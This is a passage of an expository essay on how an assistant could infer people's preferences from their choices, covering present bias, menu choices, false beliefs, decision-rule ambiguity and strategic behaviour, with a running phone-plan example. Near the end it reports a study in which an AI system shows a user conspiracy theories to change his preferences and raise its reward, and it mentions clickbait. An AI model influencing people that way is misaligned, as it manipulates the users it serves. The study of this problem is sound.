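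In Tsubota's simulation with five situations, 16 dates and 10,000 people, the true b was 0.85 and the average estimate was 0.83. But the standard error was 0.197, so a typical estimate could not distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one. The estimates of the reward parameters were far more precise. The method also assumes that people are sophisticated. A naive person's choices depend on what they wrongly expect to do later, which the data don't show.

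An exit like the one in an earlier section may help with this. *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) shows that an action that ends the problem for good can identify the discount factors of both sophisticated and naive people. This doesn't require assuming the reward of any reference action or, for sophisticated people, observing the last period.

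It is also hard to test whether people fit the model at all. *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2025) shows that an earlier test for sophisticated present bias was too lax.

An assistant that knew b and β exactly still couldn't determine the reward. For problems that end after a limited number of steps, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the reward only up to a form of potential shaping adapted to the person's discounting. In almost any such environment, some reward fits the behaviour perfectly but leads to different choices than the true reward would under a discount function that weighs the next period differently. An assistant that watches a biased person therefore can't work out what the person would do without the bias.

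At the gym door, for example, the log odds of exercising are −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so with σ = 1 the person exercises 27% of the time. A second person, for whom exercising is worth −1 and has no later benefit, would exercise just as often. Observing how often they join doesn't distinguish the two, because the reward of joining is unknown and either case can fit the observed rate with a suitable value for it. Without the bias, exercising would be worth 14 to the first person and −1 to the second, so the right advice is different. The assistant could tell them apart by making the benefit immediate. The first person would then almost always exercise, and the second would still do so 27% of the time.

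### Choosing between menus

An earlier section showed that banning an option reveals nothing new about a consistent person's reward. But asking whether people want the ban can reveal temptation, because a consistent person never gains from having fewer options. On plan B, for instance, being free to apply is worth log 4, or 1.386 units a month, to the consistent subscriber. At $10 a unit, they would want about $14 to accept a one-month ban announced in advance, so someone who would pay for the ban cannot be consistent.

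The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model of such people in 2001. A person first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Each item x has a commitment utility c(x), which is its worth when nothing else is available, and a temptation utility t(x). From any menu, the person picks the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). The menu M itself is worth

U(M) = max[c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x),

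where each maximum is over the items on the menu. The second term makes it costly to have tempting items around, even for someone who resists them.

Take a person for whom salad has c = 5 and t = 0, and cake has c = 2 and t = 2. A menu with only salad is worth 5. When cake is also available, the person still chooses salad, since its c + t is 5 and cake's is 4, but resisting the cake lowers the menu's value to 5 − 2 = 3. If cake's temptation rose to 4, the person would eat it, and the menu would be worth 2, the same as a menu with only cake.

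The table compares this person with two others. For the untempted person, salad has c = 5, cake has c = 4, and both foods have t = 0. For the person tempted by salad, salad has c = 2 and t = 3, while cake has c = 4 and t = 0.

| Menu | Tempted by cake | Untempted | Tempted by salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cake only | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Choice when both are available | Salad | Salad | Salad |

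All three would behave identically in a restaurant that serves both, because c + t is 5 for salad and 4 for cake in every case. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proves that for any record of choices from menus, however long, another preference fits equally well and ranks the single-item menus in exactly the opposite order. The first and last columns are an example of such a pair.

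Choices between menus do distinguish the three people. Only the person tempted by cake prefers the salad-only menu to the one with both. The other two are indifferent between those menus, but only one of them prefers the salad-only menu to the cake-only menu.

Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, but the assistant doesn't have to rank each menu separately. A menu's value depends only on its item with the highest c + t and its most tempting item, so the menus fall into at most 55 groups of equal value. For n items, Milli's method recovers the whole ranking with a number of comparisons that grows as n² log n, or as n log n for an approximate ranking.

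People must make these comparisons before the temptation begins, and they must foresee it. A naive person would see no reason to avoid the menu with cake. Milli also assumes that people compare menus without error.

Refusing a commitment is therefore weak evidence that someone has no self-control problem. Strack and Taubinsky point out that uncertainty also makes people value flexibility, and that some people accept commitments by mistake. In Heidhues and Strack's model, even a present-biased person who is aware of the bias never wants a shorter deadline, because the task might be easy on the extra day.

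### Commitment and incentives in the field

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen, and 28% accepted. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the control group. The locked account paid no extra interest, so a natural explanation is that customers wanted to restrain themselves, although some may have wanted protection from relatives who ask for money.

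*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (2020), by Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi, studies households in rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated mosquito nets on credit. The insecticide wears off, so a household could either pay cash for re-treatment later or include it in the original loan. Including it in the loan appeals to people who expect to put off re-treatment, but also to those who expect to be short of cash.

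The researchers combined these choices with survey answers and estimated that about two-thirds of the sample was time-inconsistent, including naive and sophisticated people. Their method identifies the preferences of sophisticated people exactly, but gives only a range for naive ones. They estimated that the resulting underinvestment in health cost about four times the price of a net.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested both commitment and incentives on about 2,000 American smartphone users. One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on their apps, which took effect the next day. This reduced their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The researchers also offered some people, chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over about three weeks. This reduced use by 56 minutes a day,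 or 39%. Part of the reduction lasted after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Using a model, the researchers attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

Incentives can also show how much people want to change. Suppose a gym bonus of $1 a visit would raise a person's expected visits from four to six. A consistent person should value the bonus at about $5, because it pays $4 for visits they would make anyway and the two extra visits are worth about 50 cents each after the effort of going. If they would pay $7 for the bonus, the extra $2 is how much they value the change in their behaviour. Someone who doesn't foresee a self-control problem won't pay this premium, so the premium measures only the part of the problem that people recognise.

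### Which preference should the assistant serve?

Suppose the assistant has learned that when the person joins the gym, they want to exercise, but when they reach the door, they want to go home. More data about their behaviour would not settle which preference the assistant should help them satisfy.

One answer is to serve the long-run preference and treat b as an error. Milli similarly focuses on what people want before temptation affects them. Many people regret giving in, which supports this answer. But the person who made the plan didn't know how tired they would be, and as the snack example showed, a later change of mind may reflect better information. This answer also makes identification hardest, because the assistant has to separate present bias from the reward.

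If the assistant instead deferred to whatever the person wants at the time, it would avoid overruling anyone and would rarely need to know b. But it would also help people spend hours on apps they had tried to limit the day before.

Under a more cautious rule, which Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed in 2009, one option is better only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. This rule can't rank exercising against skipping it, because the person chooses to exercise when planning ahead but not at the gym door. The assistant might be able to make the two preferences agree by offering an immediate treat at the door. A treat worth 1.5 would raise the value of exercising from −1 to 0.5, so the person would want to go in, as they had planned.

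The remaining option is to let people decide how far to bind themselves. This respects a sophisticated person's judgement but does little for a naive one, who will turn the offer down. A limit that the person can lift with a day's notice would stop most impulses and still let them change their mind for a good reason.

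## Can changed choices separate what people want from what they believe?

The methods so far assume that people know what their actions will lead to. When they don't, their choices depend on both what they want and what they wrongly expect, so an assistant can mistake a false belief for a dislike.

Suppose a second phone-plan subscriber applies to switch in 10.4% of months on plan A and 40% of months on plan B. The original subscriber applied at the same rates after the company announced that applications from plan B would fail. For the second subscriber, the company has announced nothing and every application succeeds. The table gives two explanations for the second subscriber's rates, both with β = 0.5 and σ = 1.

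| | Mistaken subscriber | Reluctant subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about applications from plan B | They always fail | They always succeed |
| Reward for applying on plan B | −0.405 | −2.672 |
| All other rewards | Same as the original subscriber | Same as the original subscriber |
| Application rates on plans A and B | 10.4% and 40% | 10.4% and 40% |
| Rates after learning that applications work | 20% and 75% | 10.4% and 40% |

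The mistaken subscriber would gladly leave plan B but thinks it is impossible. The reluctant subscriber knows it is possible but hates the form. An observer could not tell them apart from any record of their ordinary choices, even though the first needs to hear the facts and the second might like someone else to fill in the form.

The same trick works for any false belief. Let P̃(s'|s,a) be the chances the person believes in, and V the values they expect given those beliefs. Someone with accurate beliefs and the reward

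r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ [P̃(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)] V(s')

has the same action values, and so makes the same choices. In the example, V(A) − V(B) is 4.533 under the false belief, so the extra dislike of the form is 0.5 × 4.533 = 2.267.

### Changes that people don't notice

An intervention that a person doesn't notice provides no information about their reward, and it can mislead an assistant that assumes they noticed. Suppose the company quietly stops acting on applications from plan B. The original subscriber keeps applying in 75% of months on plan B and 20% of months on plan A. An assistant that assumed they knew about the change would conclude that they never cared what applying led to, as under the rival reward from earlier sections.

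Partial belief causes a milder version of this mistake. If the subscriber thinks each application from plan B still has an even chance of working, they apply in 62.7% of months on that plan. An assistant that assumed full belief would infer that they like the form by 0.518, when they dislike it by 0.405. Checking their behaviour on plan A, as an earlier section did, would not expose the error, because they apply in 15.1% of months on that plan, exactly as the wrong reward predicts.

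### How economists deal with beliefs

Most economists assume that people's beliefs are accurate, an assumption called rational expectations. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, recount Manski's defence of this assumption and its limits. One generation can acquire accurate expectations by watching an earlier one, but not if conditions change in between or if it sees only part of what happened. An assistant's experiment changes conditions, so the assumption is least believable during the experiment, which is when the assistant needs it.

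Another approach is to ask people what they expect. An and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people's beliefs about their own survival differed substantially from official statistics. The discrepancy led young people to save 30% too little. A researcher who assumed their beliefs were accurate might have attributed the low saving to impatience. But surveys of beliefs are scarce, and researchers can't survey the people in a historical dataset.

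In a few settings the reward is obvious, so choices can reveal beliefs instead. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied how professional tennis players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that a server only wants to win the service game. They then estimated which beliefs about the chances of a fault and of winning the rally would make sense of each server's choices.

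The players did not serve as well as they could have. Anderson and colleagues calculate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic didn't adapt. They attribute the shortfall mainly to wrong beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, because the servers' choices were close to optimal given the beliefs inferred with the model.

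That conclusion depends on how far ahead we assume the servers think. With the goal fixed, any behavior that the assumed decision rule can't explain is attributed to the servers' beliefs. If Andy Murray was planning the whole service game, his serves against Djokovic imply beliefs that give him a 58% chance of winning it. If he was thinking only about the current point, they imply 72%, which is how often he actually won. The whole-game model fitted best in only one of ten pairings of elite players.

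Researchers also disagree about whether the best players make such mistakes. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analyzed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates matched the theory of optimal play very closely. Anderson and colleagues reply that earlier work treated each serve as a separate game and ignored serves to the body.

*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) studies a simpler case, a laboratory experiment in which people choose which of two cages they think a sample came from. It infers their beliefs from these choices alone. This works if the choices contain some noise, because a person's error rate then shows how sure they were.

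Sometimes testing whether beliefs are accurate is enough. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) does this by comparing choices with what happened next. For example, if money is worth the same to someone in any weather, they will take an even bet on rain only if they think rain is at least 50% likely. If it rains after only 30% of such bets, their beliefs are wrong.

### Recovering beliefs and rewards together

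An and colleagues show that choices can sometimes reveal both beliefs and rewards. Their main method uses an approaching end date, like some of the methods for β, and assumes that the reward and the beliefs stay the same. Subtracting one date's log odds from the next date's again removes the reward:

change in log odds = β Σ [P̃(s'|s,a) − P̃(s'|s,a\*)] × (change in V(s')).

Here a\* is a reference action, and the values are those of the following period. A second equation, which also depends on the beliefs, describes how the values change as the end approaches. With enough dates, the observer can eliminate the values and solve for P̃.

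With n situations, this takes 2n consecutive dates, or four months for the two phone plans. The observer must know β, the noise distribution, and what the person believes about one action in one situation. If the observer knows the person's beliefs about that action in every situation, n + 1 dates are enough. It seems safe to assume that subscribers know that keeping a plan preserves it, so three months might be enough.

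To estimate the rewards as well, An and colleagues set the reward of one action to zero in every situation. This assumption can go badly wrong, as an earlier section showed, but the estimated beliefs don't depend on it.

Without an end date, choices don't change over time, so the method needs another source of variation. An and colleagues use an extra variable, perhaps the state of the economy, that enters the reward linearly and whose movements people predict correctly. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes a related result by Aguirregabiria and Magesan for competing firms. Given an exclusion restriction, knowing a firm's beliefs at two points is enough to recover the rest of its beliefs and its profits. Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied this result to McDonald's and Burger King in the UK and found that Burger King's beliefs were biased.

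An and colleagues applied their method to American women's decisions about paid work. Low-income households were too optimistic about their income rising, and high-income households misjudged the chance of theirs falling. The model predicts that with accurate beliefs, women in low- and middle-income households would work more and those in high-income households would work less. No one tested this prediction by giving these women accurate information.

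### Telling people the truth

Information is a useful intervention because it can change people's beliefs without changing their options or the consequences. When the assistant tells the mistaken subscriber that applications from plan B work, the subscriber's rate of applying from plan B rises from 40% to 75%. The log odds rise by 1.504, the same amount they fell when the original subscriber learned that applications would fail. If the assistant knows that the subscriber previously believed applications had no chance of success, it can again conclude that V(A) − V(B) is 3.008.

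But it usually won't know what they believed before. A large response could mean that the news corrected a big mistake, or a smaller one about something that matters a lot. The table shows what the same change in behaviour would imply under different earlier beliefs.

| Believed chance of success before the news | Implied advantage of a month of keeping plan A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.67 |
| 25% | 3.42 |
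| 50% | 4.93 |

The assistant could measure the earlier belief with a bet. Before giving the news, it makes some subscribers on plan B a one-off offer of $10 next month if they apply and the application succeeds. It offers others $10 next month for applying, whether or not the application succeeds. The second offer raises the log odds of applying by β times the worth of $10. The first raises them by that amount multiplied by the believed chance of success, so dividing the first increase by the second gives that chance. Payments still can't show how much the subscriber prefers plan A, but here they reveal the belief that makes this preference hard to identify.

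The assistant could also tell people the news first, then run the failed-applications experiment once they know the facts. That experiment identifies V(A) − V(B), which can then be used to infer what people believed before the news from how they responded to it.

If the news has no effect, the person may already have known, may not care, or may not believe it. The reluctant subscriber and a mistaken subscriber who distrusts the assistant would both stay at 40%. The bet also separates these two. If $10 is worth one unit, an offer of $10 next month for a successful application would raise the reluctant subscriber to 52.4% and leave the distrustful one at 40%.

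Showing a subscriber a few successful applications may work better than telling them about the form, because they don't have to take anyone's word for it. But a subscriber who spends a month on plan A also learns what the plan is like, so the assistant could no longer attribute the whole response to a corrected belief about the form.

### Comparing recorded histories

Machine-learning researchers often ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour instead of watching how those people act. This reduces the effect of false beliefs on people's choices, because each clip shows what an action led to.

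What the answers reveal depends on how people judge clips. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and ignore what comes after. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip a car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, even though it is the only one that contains any damage.

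Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available. This model predicted real people's answers better in a grid-world task, but it assumes that people can recognise the best actions.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption. In their model, the score of a clip is its "bootstrapped return", the rewards it contains plus the value that the person attaches to its final situation:

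r(s₀,a₀) + r(s₁,a₁) + … + V(s_T).

V can be completely wrong without distorting the estimate of r. The assistant estimates the two separately, so false beliefs about the future affect only V.

Clips let the phone subscriber compare two options that ordinary life never offers together. One clip shows a month on plan A in which the subscriber applies to switch and gets plan B, and the other shows a month of keeping plan B. Both end on plan B, so whatever the subscriber expects from the future adds the same amount to each clip and cancels out. If their answers are as noisy as their other choices, they would choose the first clip 94% of the time. This shows directly that r(A, switch) exceeds r(B, keep) by 2.785.

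Marklund and Van Roy prove that any r and V that reproduce all of a person's preferences between clips give a correct r, under two conditions:

- The person ranks endless histories by their total reward, in a model where the discount factor approaches 1.
- They rank clips by the futures they imagine following them, and they think that where a clip ends makes no difference in the very long run.

The clips must also show everything the person cares about.

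In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two gave different answers when comparing pairs of clips, but the algorithm recovered the same reward from both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, and fewer when both clips in a pair ended in the same square.

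The method fails if people judge clips by regret and have false beliefs. Someone who thinks the robot can pass through walls would then approve when it walks into one, and the assistant would conclude that they want the robot to walk into walls. This is a real possibility, since Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts people's answers better than the sum of rewards does. Asking people to judge how things turned out, rather than how well the robot chose, might reduce the risk.

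### When the decision rule is unknown too

People's choices can fail to reflect what they want because of false beliefs, but also because people forget, follow habits, misjudge risks or have the present bias discussed in the previous section. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an assistant trying to learn both a person's reward and their failings can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

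Call the process that turns a reward into choices a decision rule, d, so that π = d(r). The assistant observes π and wants r. If d could be anything, then every reward fits, because some rule turns that reward into the observed choices. For the original subscriber, the possibilities include these:

- They have the reward from the earlier sections and choose sensibly, with some noise.
- They have the opposite reward and reliably choose badly. They would be happier on plan B, and they keep leaving it.
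- They want nothing at all, and apply in 20% and 75% of months out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that appealing to simplicity doesn't help us choose the first explanation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises the result as showing that an algorithm that favours the simplest combination of reward and rule will always face degenerate solutions. A full description of the true reward and rule already contains everything needed to work out the behaviour, so describing a person who wants nothing and simply behaves that way takes hardly any more information, and may take less.

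Experiments rule out some of these explanations. If the subscriber had a fixed habit, they would keep applying in 75% of months on plan B after learning that applications fail, but they apply in only 40%.

But no number of experiments can refute a rule that can differ from one environment to the next. Suppose the assistant observes choices π₁, π₂ and so on in environments E₁, E₂ and so on. Whatever the reward, the rule "choose π₁ in E₁, π₂ in E₂, …" fits these choices perfectly. It predicts nothing about the next environment, so the assistant could never observe a choice that contradicts it.

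Requiring the same rule everywhere helps a lot but isn't enough. A person with the opposite reward who always favours worse actions to the same degree would respond to every change exactly as the subscriber does, so no experiment with failed applications, end dates or exits could tell the two apart. An assistant that mistook the subscriber for that person would try to keep the subscriber on plan B.

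We can settle this by assuming that people like money. A credit on plan B makes the subscriber more willing to be on it, and the perverse version would respond that way only if it disliked money. The assistant can't learn from choices that people like money, since that is what is in dispute, but few people would object to the assumption.

This suggests the best reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. They show that an assistant needs some assumption that doesn't come from behaviour, but that assumption can be modest. Economists and computer scientists already make stronger ones when they assume noisy optimisation with a constant discount factor. Those stronger assumptions leave only a few numbers to estimate, and experiments can test much of what remains.

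Another way to restrict the rule is to learn it where the reward is obvious and then apply it elsewhere. The tennis study takes only the first step. To take the second, the assistant would have to assume that people make the same mistakes in both settings, but a player who misjudges serves may judge phone plans well. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the rule and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

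Talking to people provides further evidence. If the subscriber says they prefer plan A, the perverse explanation looks absurd. But speech is behaviour too, so the assistant must assume that people usually mean what they say.

### How much a wrong rule distorts the reward

No assistant will have exactly the right decision rule, and a slightly wrong rule can give either a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one.

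Suppose that in 5% of months a person isn't paying attention and picks between two actions at random, but the assistant assumes the standard noise. For the subscriber on plan B, this lowers the application rate from 75% to 73.75%, and the inferred gap between the two actions falls only from 1.10 to 1.03. The error is much larger for an action that an attentive person would take once in 1,000 months, such as cancelling a phone number they have had for years. The lapses raise its rate to 2.6% of months, and the inferred gap falls from 6.9 to 3.6, so the assistant would greatly underestimate how much the person wants to avoid it.

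Research on inverse reinforcement learning has also found large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate describe work by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour caused such errors and better models reduced them. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who showed that misunderstanding which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic. For instance, a subscriber who doesn't know they can switch plans will look happy with their current one.

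When people compare clips, the assistant's choice of which clips to show can create the error. Marklund and Van Roy consider an assistant that assumes people just add up the rewards in a clip, when they also consider how it ends. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another 0.5, but the assistant mostly shows the first leading somewhere promising and the second leading somewhere bad. People will prefer the clips with the first action, and the assistant will conclude that this action is better. Depending on which endings it shows, the assistant could arrive at any ranking of the actions, even if everyone's beliefs about the future were correct.

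## What if people react to the assistant, or the change alters what they want?

Every experiment so far assumes that the subscriber responds only to the phone plans and that their reward stays the same, but both assumptions can fail. A subscriber who knows that the assistant is learning may choose a plan to teach it something or to hide something from it. The experiment may also change what the subscriber wants, since someone stuck on plan B for months might grow to like it.

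### Teaching the assistant

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a goal over either pavement or grass. The pavement is known to be acceptable, and the robot has to infer whether the grass is too. If the grass is fine, a person who only wants to reach the goal takes each route half the time, while a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. If the grass is not fine, both take the pavement.

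Suppose the robot initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement. It lowers the chance that the grass is fine to 1/3 if it assumes the person isn't teaching, and to zero if it assumes they are.

Either assumption can be wrong. If the robot doesn't recognize that the person is teaching it, it draws too weak a conclusion, which more walks would correct (after five walks on the pavement, the chance is 3%). But if it wrongly assumes the person is teaching it, it can become certain of something false after a single walk.

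Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this for any game in which the person and the assistant have the same goal. That includes assistance games, in which they share one reward that only the person knows. Call an assistant literal if it assumes that people simply pursue their reward, and pedagogic if it assumes that they are teaching. The proof has two steps:

- A literal assistant does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the teacher adapts their behaviour to help it.
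- A non-teacher does at least as well with a literal assistant as with a pedagogic one, because the literal assistant is right about them.

So a literal assistant paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic assistant paired with a non-teacher.

They tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted two points, so there were eight possible sets of rewards. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their route, and they tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

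As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic assistant did worse with people who weren't trying to teach than a literal one did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic assistant was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model described behaviour better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In a simulated population with this mixture, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. This inconsistency explains only part of the gap. Giving the pedagogic assistant a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour much better did not improve its inferences about the reward.

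Milli later found a similar problem when people can choose how to correct a robot, such as by switching it off or redirecting it. The choice is informative if people pick the most useful kind of feedback. A robot that assumes they do makes large errors when they actually pick at random, but misjudging how carefully they pick does little harm. An assistant that doesn't know whether someone is teaching should therefore interpret their choices as if they weren't.

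### Hiding a preference

People have a reason to hide a preference when someone could use it against them. In what economists call the ratchet effect, for example, workers on performance pay hold back because they expect the firm to respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, found strong evidence of this in an experiment that paid people for each unit of work.

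People also hide preferences from recommendation algorithms. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models a user who avoids clicking on something they like because the click would change what they see later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) points out that people's choices on such a platform depend not only on their interests but also on what they believe about the algorithm and whether they look ahead.

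The same behaviour can spoil the failed-applications experiment. Suppose the company announces that applications from plan B will fail, and the subscriber realises this is a test of how much they want plan A. The table shows what the assistant would infer if it took the subscriber's response at face value.

| Subscriber's aim | Application rate on plan B after the announcement | Inferred advantage of a month of keeping plan A |
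|---|---|---|
| Only their own satisfaction | 40% | 2.67 |
| To show how much they want plan A | 20% | 3.65 |
| To look as if they don't care which plan they have | 75% | 1.16 |

In the last row, the assistant infers the rival reward introduced in earlier sections. The check on plan A would catch a subscriber who hid their preference only on plan B, because they would apply in 8.5% of months on plan A, while the rival reward predicts 20%. A subscriber who also kept applying in 20% of months on plan A would pass the check.

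Hiding means the subscriber sends useless forms in months when they would rather not. On plan B this leaves them worse off by 0.25 units a month, or about $2.50 at the earlier rate of $10 a unit. But keeping plan A for a month is worth about $27 more to them than keeping plan B. If the company could use knowledge of that difference to raise the price of plan A, the subscriber could easily gain more from hiding than they lose.

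Milli and Dragan's theorem doesn't help here, because the subscriber and the company want different things. A better approach is to remove the subscriber's motive for hiding their preferences. In experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. A subscriber who could easily move to another company would likewise have less to fear from being understood. An assistant that works for the subscriber could also promise not to share what it learns, though this only helps if the subscriber believes it.

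### When each side responds to the other

So far the assistant has set the rules and then watched. But the subscriber may also care about what the assistant does. Suppose it sometimes calls at the end of the month, and the subscriber must decide whether to apply before knowing if it will call. The reward can now differ for every combination of plan, action and call, so there are eight rewards to find instead of four.

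Liu and Lin, whose airline study appears in an earlier section, work out what variation this requires. One obstacle is potential shaping, and overcoming it still requires a second set of transition probabilities. A separate obstacle is that the subscriber's choices reflect only an average over calls and no calls. If the averages are the same, a subscriber who loves calls on one plan and hates them on the other may behave just like one who doesn't care about calls.

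More transition probabilities can't remove the second obstacle. The assistant also has to vary how often it calls. If there are n situations and the other party has B actions, the assistant needs at least (nB − 1)/(n − 1) different patterns of behaviour, rounded up. For two plans and two options (call or don't), that is three patterns. Liu and Lin's two-by-two example has the same structure. With three patterns and one set of transition probabilities, the observer can find only six independent facts about the eight rewards. A second set of transition probabilities supplies the seventh, leaving only the usual constant undetermined.

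At least one pattern must also make calls more likely on one plan than on the other. If calls were always equally likely on both plans, the subscriber could do nothing to get more or fewer of them, so we could not tell from their choices whether they like being called.

As with the failed applications, very small differences could pass the rank test but reveal little, so the patterns need to be far apart. The problem is worse if the reward depends on a particular combination of actions by two other parties, such as the assistant and the phone company. Then a tenth as much variation in their behaviour requires about 10,000 times as much data.

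An assistant has an advantage over economists who study airlines, because it controls one side of the interaction and can choose very different patterns of calls. But these results assume that each party follows a stable rule that the other knows. An assistant that keeps adjusting its calls as it learns would break this assumption, so it should keep each pattern the same long enough for the subscriber to get used to it.

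Changing who interacts with whom also creates variation. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that three people can form three pairs, and that a reward that explains someone's behaviour with one partner may not explain it with another. If people also care about their partners' rewards, more ambiguity remains. Observing each person in two groups can still identify everyone's reward up to a constant if a rank condition holds for every pair.

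*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing only one fixed pair of behaviours may not even reveal a reward good enough to reproduce how one party would best respond to the other. When the rank conditions fail, the method in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) keeps every reward that fits the data, up to a size limit, instead of picking one.

### When the assistant changes the reward

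Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose rewards an AI system can change. They write the reward as r_θ(s,a), where s is the situation, a is the system's action, and θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can affect both s and θ.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially rates at −100. If the system does so anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further showing at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him therefore produces a positive total from the third showing onwards.

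A system that always used Bob's initial ratings would not try to change him. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he gave those ratings, it would keep him one, even if he later started to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". An assistant that runs its experiments once and then pursues the resulting reward forever risks the same thing.

Making the system short-sighted isn't a reliable solution either. It prevents slow kinds of manipulation but encourages clickbait, which gets immediate attention but eventually makes people trust the system less.

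Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system and find that each one either encourages unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. One of the cautious objectives is a useful standard for experiments. It allows a course of action only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. A short run of failed applications might meet this standard if better advice later made up for the extra months on plan B, judged by both the old reward and the new one.

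Some researchers go further and question whether there is a reward to find before the interaction begins. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences as they act, use tools and answer questions. They draw on several kinds of evidence:

- After choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less.
- People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two contain the same information.
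- People's preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them, and on the order of the questions.

On this view, asking about a preference is already an intervention. But Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences mostly when they were already weak or uncertain. An experiment is therefore more likely to create a preference between two nearly equal phone plans than to reverse the subscriber's strong preference for plan A.

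### Changing how people report what they want

People may also change their answers without changing what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to cause such changes on purpose. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of an AI system's behaviour to train it.

The researchers taught people how a delivery game awarded points and asked them to compare short clips of a vehicle's route. They tried to get people to judge the clips either by total reward or by regret, the measure of decision quality from the previous section. Since everyone learned the same points, differences between groups should mainly reflect how people turned the points into answers.

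The first of three interventions showed people each clip's total reward or regret. The second trained people to calculate one of these and use it. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Moved answers towards total reward? | Moved answers towards regret? |
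|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The untrained group's answers were already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to make people consider a route's endpoint significantly moved their answers towards regret instead.

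Answers that fit the assumed model better usually led to better inferred rewards. The exception came from people trained to use total reward. They did use it, but the rewards inferred from their answers performed poorly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to an identification problem with total reward. An assistant that gets people to answer in the way it expects must still check that it can identify the reward from those answers.

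The phone subscriber's real choices can help show whether training changed their reward or only how they answer. If their comparisons of clips change after training but their application rates don't, the training probably affected only their answers. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because training people to focus on immediate outcomes could also change how they make decisions.

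### Testing whether the reward stayed the same

One test is to add a third environment, which gives the assistant three application rates for checking the model instead of one.

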